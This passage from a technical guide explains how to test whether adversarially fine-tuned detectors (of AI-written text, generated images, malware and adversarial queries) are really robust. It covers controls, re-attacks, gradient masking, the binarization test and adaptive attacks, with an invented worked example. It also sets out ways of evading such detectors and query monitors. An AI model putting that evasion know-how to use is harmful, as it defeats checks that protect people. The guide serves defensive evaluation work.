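Cui and colleagues set each threshold on 3,000 human texts, aiming to flag 0.1% of them, then checked it on 7,521 other human texts. The second set is necessary because a threshold always looks accurate on the data used to choose it. The researchers also checked each kind of writing separately, since the overall false positive rate can be acceptable even when the detector wrongly flags many texts of one kind, such as reviews.

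The attack has to use the same threshold as the detector. Suppose $f_1$ flags every text that scores 0.2 or more, but the attack software stops as soon as the score drops below 0.5. The software will report success for a text scoring 0.4, which $f_1$ still flags.

### Three controls

The attack on $f_0$ is the starting point. It also tests the set-up, because an attack that fails on an undefended detector probably contains a mistake.

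To show what further training does by itself, a copy of $f_0$, called $f_c$, should be fine-tuned in the same way as $f_1$ but with clean inputs in place of the attacked ones. Winter and colleagues included such a control for YOLOv3.

The size of this effect is hard to guess. *Renofeation* (2020) found that attacks built on a pre-trained model worked less often on adapted versions that had moved further from it. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples transfer better between models related by fine-tuning than between models trained independently. The team therefore has to measure whether old examples still work on $f_c$.

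The third control is the set of stored examples from step 5. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected to a benchmark that built attacks on undefended models, replayed them on defended ones and called the result a white-box test. Replayed files are still useful when tested alongside a re-attack. Together, the columns below distinguish several explanations for an apparent improvement.

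| Stored examples against $f_c$ | Stored examples against $f_1$ | New attack on $f_1$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Mostly succeeds | Any further training spoils the old examples |
| Mostly succeed | Mostly fail | Mostly succeeds | $f_1$ learned to handle the old examples |
| Mostly succeed | Mostly fail | Mostly fails | $f_1$ became harder for this attack to fool |
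| Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Mostly fails | Unclear until the team also attacks $f_c$ |

In the last case, if a new attack on $f_c$ mostly succeeds, the robustness came from the adversarial examples. If it mostly fails, either ordinary training was enough or the attack is too weak.

*Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection* (2022) comes close to this design. It tested XDA, a neural network that finds where each function begins and ends in a compiled program. The attack inserts a few bytes after a function, where they never run but can mislead the network. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores better for the defender.

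| Training data for XDA | Old attack patterns | New search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 0.198 | Not reported |
| Also programs with harmless padding | 0.338 | Not reported |
| Also programs with attack patterns | 0.938 | 0.488 |

Training with padding alone raised the score on the old patterns by 0.140, although the padding contained no attack. Training on the attack patterns raised it much further, but a new search undid more than half of the total gain. Some real hardening may remain, since the score after the new search, 0.488, is still well above the original 0.198. Measuring how much of that hardening came from the attack patterns would have required a new search on the version trained with padding.

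The improvement came with a lower F1 score on an ordinary test collection, 0.810 compared with 0.935 for the version trained with padding. The final version's score fell to 0.427 under attacks that inserted 3 bytes instead of 4, and to 0.430 under attacks that inserted 8.

### What the attacker can see and how long it can search

An attacker with the parameters can run any attack that an attacker without them can, so a test with full access allows the widest range of attacks. But gradient attacks sometimes fail where cruder ones succeed, so Carlini and colleagues recommend adding at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one that uses only the detector's verdict. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only scores or verdicts sometimes worked better when the detector's loss was hard to differentiate.

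If the threat model lets the attacker only query the detector, the attacker may need a surrogate. The team should then collect new answers from $f_1$, train a surrogate on them, attack the surrogate and test the resulting inputs on $f_1$. A surrogate trained on the answers of $f_0$ would be a copy of the old detector.

An attacker that learns should also be trained again on $f_1$, because what it learned from one detector may not work against another. Kozák and colleagues trained a malware-altering program against one detector, which it evaded with 53.84% of files. It succeeded with 11.41% against a different detector, MalConv, and with 2.31% on average against leading antivirus products. Against the antivirus products, it did worse than random edits of the same kinds, which evaded them 11.65% of the time.

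All the detectors should face the same number of steps, restarts and queries. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, count both the passes that compute a score and those that compute a gradient, and keep the best example found at any point in the search, not the last one. The attacks should also use the same software. In their benchmark, which scores attacks from 0% to 100% by how close they come to the best known results, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one library's version and 26% in another's. If a team switched libraries between $f_0$ and $f_1$, $f_1$ could look more robust only because the attack on it was weaker.

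Step sizes and similar settings that suited $f_0$ may not suit $f_1$. The team can tune these settings separately for each detector on development inputs, with equal effort for both.

The search also needs enough steps. Eddoubi and colleagues stopped PGD after ten steps because longer searches overfitted their surrogates and transferred less well. That reason doesn't apply when the attack has direct access to $f_1$. Carlini and colleagues expect full-access attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255 on common image datasets. They also report that ten random starting points work well.

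A longer attack time is not in itself evidence of robustness. If the search takes ten seconds instead of one but still succeeds, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* counts the detector as no more robust. But if the real service limits queries, that limit belongs in the threat model, and the team should report the attack's success rate at that limit.

### Checking that the attacked input still works

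A pixel cap is easy to enforce automatically. For text and software, the attack can satisfy its formal limits and still return something useless.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether changed texts kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. Texts from the attack TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those from another attack averaged 2.70. When they tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of its earlier successes had depended on changes that failed these stricter requirements.

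They advise asking directly about meaning, because people may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". When people checked 5,581 of its texts, the original label still applied to 61.1% to 73.9% of them, depending on the attack.

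Those texts came from tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, where changing the meaning can change the correct answer. In AI-text detection, the correct answer usually stays the same, because an AI-written essay is still AI-written even if the attack garbles it. The meaning check matters there because a student can't hand in a garbled essay.

*A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) describes two ways to preserve a program's behaviour during an attack. The attack can avoid changing parts of the file that affect what the program does, or the tester can run each changed program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and discard those that behave differently. Kozák and colleagues used a sandbox to check each type of edit before the attack. They made one edit at a time to 100 harmless programs, ran every program three times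 before and after, and compared the behaviour. Harmless programs suited this test because malware may act differently when it detects a sandbox.

When one existing tool added a new section to each of the 100 programs, only 4 still worked, compared with 98 when the paper's own tool did so. Testing single edits is quick but can miss faults that appear only when several edits are combined, so a team should also run at least a sample of the finished files.

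An invalid example should count as a failed attack and stay in the denominator. Ideally, the attack checks validity during the search, so that it can replace an invalid change with another. If testers check only at the end, $f_1$ may look robust merely because the search spent its steps on invalid changes. Whenever validity is checked, testers must apply the same rules to $f_0$ and $f_1$.

### Combining several attacks

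A real attacker can try one attack after another, so an input counts as broken if any of them breaks it. Suppose attack $A$ breaks 10% of the inputs and attack $B$ breaks 12%. If every input that $A$ breaks is also one that $B$ breaks, the combined rate is 12%. If there is no overlap, it is 22%. In general,

$$\max(p_A, p_B) \;\le\; p_{A \text{ or } B} \;\le\; \min(1,\; p_A + p_B).$$

The team can't tell from the two rates alone where in this range the true figure lies, so it has to record the outcome for each input. The average of the two rates, 11%, is too low in every case. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for ranking defences by such averages.

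The stored examples belong in the combined rate too, because an attacker could submit them. One version of Novo's traffic detector missed far more stored examples than new ones, so leaving out the stored ones would have hidden most of its weakness.

Every attack must be run on the same inputs. DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for one attack on a defended model, measured on 134 images, and 16.3% for a stronger attack, measured on 1,000. Those rates correspond to about 52 and 163 successes.

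### How much a sample can show

Suppose an attack fails on all 300 test inputs. If its true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no success is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01,$$

so the result still allows a true rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. For other counts, Cui and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which gives the same answer for 0 in 300. They accept a detector only if the bound on its false-positive rate is at most 1% for every kind of text.

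The check is harder to pass when a group is small. The detector RADAR flagged only two of the 7,521 human texts but failed the check with a bound of 1.20%. Both texts must have been reviews, because the test set held only 521 reviews and 1,000 texts of each other kind, and two flagged texts in 1,000 would have given a bound of about 0.6%.

Neither ten attempts on each of 30 fakes nor 300 paraphrases of a few articles count as 300 independent trials. The bound also applies only to this attack with these settings, and a stronger attack may succeed much more often.

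The success rate of an attack with random steps also varies from run to run. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times, the average success rate was 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs on the same model could easily differ by ten points. Fine-tuning has a random element too, so a team that wants to judge its training method, not just one detector, should repeat the training and attack each resulting detector.

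### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has a detector, $f_0$, for AI-written product reviews. Attack $A$ uses the detector's gradients to choose replacement words, and attack $B$ uses the detector's scores to guide rewrites of whole sentences. Both may change at most 15% of the words, and human judges must agree that the meaning is preserved. The company fine-tunes $f_0$ on examples from $A$ to get $f_1$, and trains a control, $f_c$, on the same number of ordinary reviews.

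It sets each detector's threshold on 2,000 human reviews so that 1% are flagged. On 2,000 other human reviews, $f_0$ flags 22, $f_c$ flags 20 and $f_1$ flags 24. The company then takes 500 AI-written reviews that it has not used before. Without any attack, $f_0$ misses 20 of them, and $f_c$ and $f_1$ miss 15 each. The attacks give these raw counts:

| Attack and source | Judged by | Passed as human | Of these, meaning lost | Counted as missed |
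|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ on $f_0$ | $f_0$ | 489 | 9 | 480 |
| $A$ on $f_0$ (stored) | $f_c$ | 316 | 6 | 310 |
| $A$ on $f_0$ (stored) | $f_1$ | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| $A$ on $f_c$ | $f_c$ | 485 | 10 | 475 |
| $A$ on $f_1$ | $f_1$ | 423 | 33 | 390 |
| $B$ on $f_0$ | $f_0$ | 446 | 16 | 430 |
| $B$ on $f_c$ | $f_c$ | 442 | 17 | 425 |
| $B$ on $f_1$ | $f_1$ | 391 | 31 | 360 |

The company compares its records for each review and counts the reviews that got past each detector under at least one of the two new attacks. The counts are 485 for $f_0$, 480 for $f_c$ and 420 for $f_1$. The 20 stored examples that $f_1$ missed all came from reviews already among the 420, so they don't change the count. Dividing each count by 500 gives the rates in the finished table. The 500 include reviews that a detector misses without an attack, because an attacker can submit those unchanged.

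| Detector | Human reviews flagged | AI reviews missed, no attack | Stored examples from $A$ missed | New attack $A$ | New attack $B$ | $A$ or $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | 1.1% | 4% | 96% | 96% | 86% | 97% |
| $f_c$ | 1.0% | 3% | 62% | 95% | 85% | 96% |
| $f_1$ | 1.2% | 3% | 4% | 78% | 72% | 84% |

If the company had tested only on the stored examples, it would have reported that fine-tuning cut the miss rate from 96% to 4%, a drop of 92 points. In the control, ordinary training also cut the miss rate on those examples by 34 points, but it gave almost no protection against a new attack.

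The adversarial fine-tuning did help. Under a new run of $A$, $f_1$ misses 78% of the reviews, compared with 95% for $f_c$. The sampling error on the 78% is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance in the choice of reviews doesn't explain the difference. $f_1$ also does better against $B$, which wasn't used in the training. More of the texts that passed $f_1$ had lost their meaning than of those that passed $f_c$, which suggests that the attack had to make more damaging changes.

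Attack $A$ succeeds on 77% of the reviews that $f_1$ caught before the attack (375 of 485) and 96% of those that $f_0$ caught (460 of 480). An attacker who tries both attacks still gets 84% of all the reviews past the fine-tuned detector.

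## Check that a failed attack was strong enough

A re-attack can mostly fail either because hardly any input within the budget fools the detector or because the search missed the inputs that do. A low attack success rate doesn't show which reason applies. The second is common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on an effect that makes gradient attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples.

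### When the gradient misleads the search

That effect is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are too flat or too misleading for an attack to follow.

A flat gradient can come from simple rounding. Suppose a detector takes one number $x$, computes $s = 40(x - 0.5)$, converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and flags the input if $p \ge 0.5$. A fake has $x = 0.6$, and the attacker may change $x$ by at most 0.2. Then $s = 4$, $p$ is about 0.98 and the slope of $p$ with respect to $x$ is about 0.7. An attack that follows this slope lowers $x$, and the fake passes once $x$ drops below 0.5.

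Multiplying $s$ by 10 doesn't change its sign for any input, so the detector makes the same decisions. But the fake now has $s = 40$, and $p$ differs from 1 by about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1 and gives a slope of zero, so the attack never changes the input. Its success rate on this fake falls from 100% to 0%, although the detector is no more robust. An attack that used $s$ instead of $p$ would still work.

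A gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose the attacker may change a number by at most 0.3 in either direction, and the detector flags scores of 0 or more. The score varies as shown below, with straight lines between the points.

| Change | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

From the starting point, the score falls towards the right, so FGSM, the one-step attack, moves the full 0.3 to the right. It ends at a score of 1.4, where the detector catches the input more easily than the original. A small-step attack from the same starting point gets stuck in the dip at +0.1. Only changes close to −0.3 fool the detector, and a small-step attack reaches them if it starts between −0.3 and −0.1. A single random start therefore succeeds a third of the time, and at least one of ten random starts succeeds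 about 98% of the time.

Training on one-step examples can produce this kind of score by weakening the one-step attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that one-step attacks on models trained this way produced examples that even undefended models classified easily. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named the sudden form of this failure "catastrophic overfitting".

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained an image classifier on FGSM examples at a budget of 8/255 and tested it during training with ten-step PGD. Within one pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, but it still resisted FGSM, and its accuracy on clean images rose. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have missed the collapse.

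A short PGD attack also failed to reveal the problem. With three steps of 2/255, accuracy under attack appeared to rise to 86%, but those steps can change a colour value by at most 6/255 in total, which is less than the budget allows.

*Fast is better than free* suggests measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch during training and stopping early if it collapses. Pan instead resets the parameters to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops. This prevented the collapse in every run of a modified training method but did not work for plain FGSM training.

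Novo's traffic detector, which resisted a new FGSM attack but not the stored examples from the first round, may be a milder case.

### Give the attack a problem with a known answer

One way to find out whether a search is good enough is to run it where an adversarial example certainly exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this with what they call the binarization test:

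1. Take a clean input and draw many random points well inside the budget around it. Draw at least one more point exactly on the edge of the budget.
2. Run all these points through the network and record the values that reach its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new linear one that has two classes. Train it to put the clean input and the inner points in one class and the edge point in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this input.
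4. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from the clean input. The edge point is within the budget and belongs to the other class, so at least one adversarial example exists.
5. Repeat this for many inputs. The test score is the share for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95.
6. Try random changes as well, about as many per input as the attack made queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, a high score means little.

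Everything before the last layer stays the same, so whatever obstructs the attack on the original network will probably obstruct it here too.

If the test is too easy, any attack will pass, and if it is too hard, even a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random guessing. In their example, the defended model still classified 32.32% of images correctly under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under a self-tuning version of PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As they made the test harder, the test scores of the two PGD attacks dropped, while FAB kept a perfect score.

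Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, all with flawed original evaluations. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. In eleven of the thirteen cases the original attack failed the test, so the developers could have discovered that their evaluation was weak before publishing it.

One of the two newly broken defences had reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%, the share of attacked images that the model still classified correctly. Its attack scored 0.04 on the test, finding an adversarial example for only 4% of inputs although every input had one. Because of a bug, some layers of the network kept changing while the attack searched for adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and the defence's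 robust accuracy fell to about 1%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the label the model had predicted, even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The altered network in the test never makes mistakes on clean inputs, so this bug had no effect there. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

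A failing score shows that the attack is too poor to support a claim of robustness, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Even a successful attack can have room for improvement, as four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences still failed the test.

### The version for defences that include a detector

Some defences combine a classifier with a separate detector of adversarial inputs, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests to check whether an attack can get past both the classifier and the detector.

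The regular test uses an edge point that the detector does not flag. The attack must find an input that changes the classifier's answer without being flagged. However, the detector may flag very few inputs in this artificial problem, in which case an attack that ignores the detector could pass.

The inverted test reverses the detector's verdict and uses an edge point that the detector originally flagged. The attack has to find an input that both changes the classifier's answer and sets off the detector. An attack has to pass both tests, which is difficult if it ignores the detector.

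The second newly broken defence included a detector, which Zimmermann and colleagues set to a false-positive rate of 5%. The original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

An ordinary deepfake detector with a linear last layer needs only the basic test. The tests of all thirteen defences capped how much each pixel could change. For AI-written text, testers would have to draw the inner and edge points from the permitted rewordings instead.

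### Look for trouble in the search

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) inspect the progress of a gradient attack without changing the model. They describe six ways the attack can fail and give a measurable sign and a remedy for each.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth approximation of that part when computing gradients |
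| Noise makes the gradient uninformative | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over many random variations |
| The software discards a good result | The last input fails, but an earlier one in the same search succeeded | Return the best input found |
| The search stops too early | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
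| The attack searches a simplified model | The example fools the simplified model but not the complete one | Include every part of the defence in the search |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the quantity that the attack tries to lower |

If there is no limit on the size of the change, a successful change always exists, so an attack that still fails must have a poor search method. The third failure is easy to overlook because it comes from ordinary software. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

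They repeated several flawed evaluations with the remedies applied, using 100 images for each. Defensive distillation, a training method that causes the rounding problem described above, had 95% robust accuracy under the original attack and 1% under the repaired one. Two defences that reject suspicious images fell from 77% to 1% and from 75% to 3%. An ordinary adversarially trained model showed none of the six signs and kept 48% robust accuracy, so the method does not make every defence look broken.

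These checks are necessary even when the attack is a strong standard one. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, on the defence that fell from 77% to 1%. Robust accuracy was 3% with one loss function and 68% with another. They also examined six published models with good robustness results. APGD without a budget failed on at least two of ten images for every model, so the published figures may be too high.

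Choosing well-tested attack software can prevent some of these failures. AttackBench, the benchmark Cinà and colleagues used to compare libraries, covers 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. For each classifier, it plots accuracy against the size of the permitted change, with one curve per attack. It then draws a combined curve from the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each size, and scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to the combined one.

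Four attacks, σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD, did consistently well. Cinà and colleagues trace the large differences between versions of the same attack to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. The scores help in choosing an attack, but they are relative to the other attacks in the benchmark and don't guarantee success on a new detector, as the 68% for APGD shows.

### Gradient masking in detectors of generated images

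Gradient masking also occurs in undefended detectors. In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors of generated images with a budget of 8/255. They compared I-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step, PGD, which differs only in starting from a random point, and their own attack, FPBA. The table gives each attack's success rate with full access to the detector, counting only the real and generated images that the detector classified correctly before the attack.

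| Detector | Generator of the fake images | I-FGSM | PGD | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | ProGAN | 52.1% | 78.3% | 98.9% |
| MobileNet | ProGAN | 75.4% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| CNNSpot | Stable Diffusion | 78.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| MobileNet | Stable Diffusion | 58.9% | 97.1% | 100% |

On average, the random start raised the success rate from 66.2% to 93.1%. A tester who used only I-FGSM would have concluded that the detectors resisted about a third of the attacks.

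Diao and colleagues first suspected gradient masking because adding momentum to I-FGSM, which usually strengthens the attack, hardly helped. Most of the gradients they measured on CNNSpot were close to zero. Adding a random start to the momentum attack improved transfer. The average success rate of examples built against CNNSpot and tested on seven other detectors rose from 40.4% to 58.6%.

The same study shows that averaging success rates over real and generated images can mislead. When Diao and colleagues built FPBA examples on CNNSpot and tested them on a detector called LGrad, the attack succeeded on 50.2% of images overall, but on 85.8% of the generated images and only 14.6% of the real ones. The 85.8% figure measures how many fakes get through.

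They then tried to make CNNSpot and UnivFD robust with two established min-max training methods, PGD-AT and TRADES, and attacked the resulting detectors with PGD.

| Detector and training | ProGAN: clean accuracy | ProGAN: accuracy under PGD | Stable Diffusion: clean accuracy | Stable Diffusion: accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, PGD-AT | 50.6% | 49.9% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| CNNSpot, TRADES | 50.1% | 6.5% | 55.2% | 9.4% |
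| UnivFD, PGD-AT | 69.6% | 0% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| UnivFD, TRADES | 95.5% | 0% | 56.8% | 0% |

None of these detectors is useful. Most do little better than guessing on clean images, and the one that still works on them has no resistance to PGD. The first row is the most misleading, because PGD lowered CNNSpot's accuracy on ProGAN images by only 0.7 points. That small drop isn't evidence of robustness, since a detector that gives every image the same label also scores 50% on a balanced test, with or without an attack.

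Diao and colleagues say that the training failed to converge. They think the detectors rely early on fragile traces left by image generators, which adversarial changes quickly destroy. They conclude that adversarial training is not a reliable defence in this field, but they tested only two detectors and two training methods, so another method could still work. Mavali and colleagues' more strongly protected UnivFD would be a counterexample if they attacked it directly.

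Later work found no sign of robustness in another family of detectors, which rebuild an image with a generator and measure the error. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked three of them with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, and their accuracy fell to nearly 0%.

### An attack with the wrong goal

A search can also fail because it optimizes the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that have an extra "dummy" class for every real one. Training steers an adversarial picture of a cat towards "dummy cat", which the classifier converts back to "cat" in its final answer.

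Suppose a picture has these scores before and after an attack:

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 1 | 2 | Cat |
| After | 1 | 6 | 2 | Cat |

AutoAttack tries to push the score for "cat" below the highest other score. It succeeds here, but the final answer is still correct. To cause a mistake, the attack would have to push both "cat" and "dummy cat" below another class, such as "dog".

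Yu and colleagues built an attack with that goal. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading defence of this kind had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack's 4,900 steps. The new attack lowered it to 32.01% with 100 steps and 29.52% with 1,000. Accuracy was already below AutoAttack's final figure after three steps, so running AutoAttack for longer would probably not have helped much. The robust accuracy of two related defences fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

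Testers can catch this kind of mismatch by running every input the attack returns through the complete system. If the system's final answer is correct for an input recorded as a successful attack, the attack was optimizing the wrong objective.

### A claimed success rate of zero

Query-monitoring detectors protect a classifier by storing users' queries and checking them for signs of a search for adversarial inputs, such as many similar images in a row. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) re-tested three of these detectors, AdvQDet, QPA and GWAD. Their developers had claimed that an advanced attack called OARS succeeded 0% of the time against each one.

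The AdvQDet detector uses the image model CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned to produce similar representations of all the queries an attack derives from one image. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports average detection rates of 97% with three queries and 99% with five, and claims robustness to adaptive attacks.

Ali and colleagues also measured a success rate of 0% for OARS against AdvQDet. But AdvQDet flagged all but the first three of the attack's 700 queries, so OARS had almost no information to work with. The result shows that AdvQDet stops OARS, but it provides little evidence of how well AdvQDet would work against an attack whose queries it flags less often.

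They therefore designed an attack for monitors of this kind and ran it on 200 images. They also restarted it with new random settings, which the original evaluation did not include. The success rates below are shares of all 200 images and include successes from earlier runs. The budget is the largest permitted change to any colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Runs so far | Success rate against AdvQDet |
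|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.07 | 16 | 54% |
| 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% |

AdvQDet used a budget of 0.05, so 39% is the result to compare with its claim. The 75.5% came from a budget almost twice as large. The number of runs rose along with the budget, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed to the later increase. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their success at the original budget was limited, but 39% is still far above 0%.

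The other two monitors failed against an existing query attack, Square Attack. QPA's developers had tested it mostly with a limit on the overall size of the change. Square Attack succeeded 1% of the time under that kind of limit, but 32.5% of the time in a single run that instead capped the change to each colour value at 0.05. Against GWAD, it succeeded 63.8% of the time with a cap of only 0.01. Nearly all of those images also met the limit set by GWAD's developers, so that limit doesn't explain the difference.

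### A short list of checks

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) checked for gradient masking by comparing PGD with the score-based attack SPSA, and found signs of it in only one type of model. *Fluently Lying* (2026) found that full-access attacks on an object detector had a strong effect while transferred examples had almost none, which is the opposite of the pattern gradient masking usually produces.

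Passing the checks does not prove that an attack was strong enough; they are more useful for finding bad evaluations. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers have come to treat five common signs of masked gradients as a conclusive test, although some masked models don't show them.

| Check | Distrust a low success rate if |
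|---|---|
| Remove the budget | The attack still fails on some inputs |
| Add steps and random starts | The success rate rises clearly |
| Try one-step, transferred and gradient-free attacks | Any of them beats the full-access gradient attack |
| Run the binarization test | The score is below 0.95 or close to that of random guessing |
| Run the returned inputs through the complete detector | Its verdicts differ from the attack's own count |
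| Measure accuracy on clean inputs, separately for real and fake ones | The detector is close to guessing, or gives nearly everything the same label |
| Count the queries that a monitor blocked | It blocked nearly all of them from the start |

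## Test against an attacker who adapts to the defence

A re-attack changes only the source detector, from $f_0$ to $f_1$. An adaptive attack also changes the search's objective or method to suit the defence. If fine-tuning changed only the detector's parameters, the old objective of lowering the detector's score is still the right one. A real attacker would at least rerun the old attack on $f_1$, and one who studies $f_1$ may do better.

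### When the old attack has the wrong aim

Developers often add something while they fine-tune, such as a filter that cleans the input or a second detector. Suppose a company runs $f_1$ beside another detector, $g$, and flags a text if either one gives it a score of 0.5 or more. The old attack looks only at $f_1$. It prefers a text that scores 0.1 on $f_1$ and 0.9 on $g$ to a text that scores 0.4 on both, although only the text with two scores of 0.4 gets through. An attack on the pair should instead lower

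$$\max\left(f_1(x'),\; g(x')\right).$$

The old attack could fail here almost every time even if both detectors were easy to fool together.

An added filter causes a similar problem. Mixup Inference blends an image with other images before classifying it. Its developers added it to a CIFAR-10 classifier that adversarial training had already made somewhat robust. The classifier alone kept 42.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. With the blending step, it kept about 57% under an attack that the developers had designed for this defence. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending step and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 43.9%, so nearly all of the apparent gain had come from the earlier attack's poor handling of the blending.

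### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

The same problem came up in early work on detecting adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

- An oblivious attacker builds examples against the unprotected classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists.
- A white-box attacker knows the detector's parameters and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together.
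- A black-box attacker knows how the developers trained the detector but doesn't have its parameters, and so trains a similar one to attack.

The white-box attacks defeated all ten detectors.

Several of the ten detectors were trained on adversarial examples, including two that worked in much the same way. One was a handwritten-digit classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial images, and the other was a separate network that classified images as normal or adversarial. Against the oblivious attacker, they caught 98.5% and 98%, respectively, of new adversarial examples generated against the unprotected classifier, but the white-box attack succeeded every time against both.

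Carlini and Wagner needed only their ordinary attack for the retrained classifier, because "adversarial" was just another class the attack had to avoid. They had to write a new objective for the separate detector network, so they combined the classifier and detector into one function that returned "adversarial" if the detector flagged the image and the classifier's answer otherwise. They could then attack that function like any other classifier.

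The size of the change is more informative here than the 100% success rate, because this attack has no fixed limit on how much it can alter an image and searches for the smallest change that works. On the unprotected classifier, the average change was 2.05, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. It was 10% larger for the retrained classifier (2.26) and 13% larger for the separate detector (2.31). Black-box attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than black-box attacks needed on an undefended classifier.

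Another of the ten defences blurred each image slightly before classifying it, which undid 80% of the oblivious attacker's examples. But a network's first layer can do the blurring, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier together as a single network. The changes to images that fooled this network were, on average, no larger than those that fooled the classifier without the blur.

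A first adaptive attack can also fail. One defence switched off random parts of the network and flagged images on which its outputs varied. Carlini and Wagner's first combined objective rarely produced a working adversarial example, because its gradients were hard to follow. They replaced it with one that fooled several fixed versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. The defence still made the attack harder, since the average change to the image rose by about 80%. But if they had stopped after the first objective, they would have greatly overestimated the defence.

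### A careful defence that kept some of its robustness

By 2020 most developers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been tested this way. They at first thought one of the thirteen would survive.

This defence, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, has one detector for each class of image. Min-max training teaches the "dog" detector to accept dogs and to reject attacked pictures of anything else. In one version, an ordinary classifier first labels the image, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects it. An attacker with a picture of a cat might make the classifier label it "dog", but must also make the dog detector accept it.

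The developers' attack fooled the classifier first and then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the one for "cat". The detector with that score may not match the classifier's label. If the classifier labels the picture "dog" and the attack raises the horse detector's score, the system still rejects the picture, and the attack has wasted part of its budget.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class $t$ in advance and maximised

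$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') & \text{while this is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

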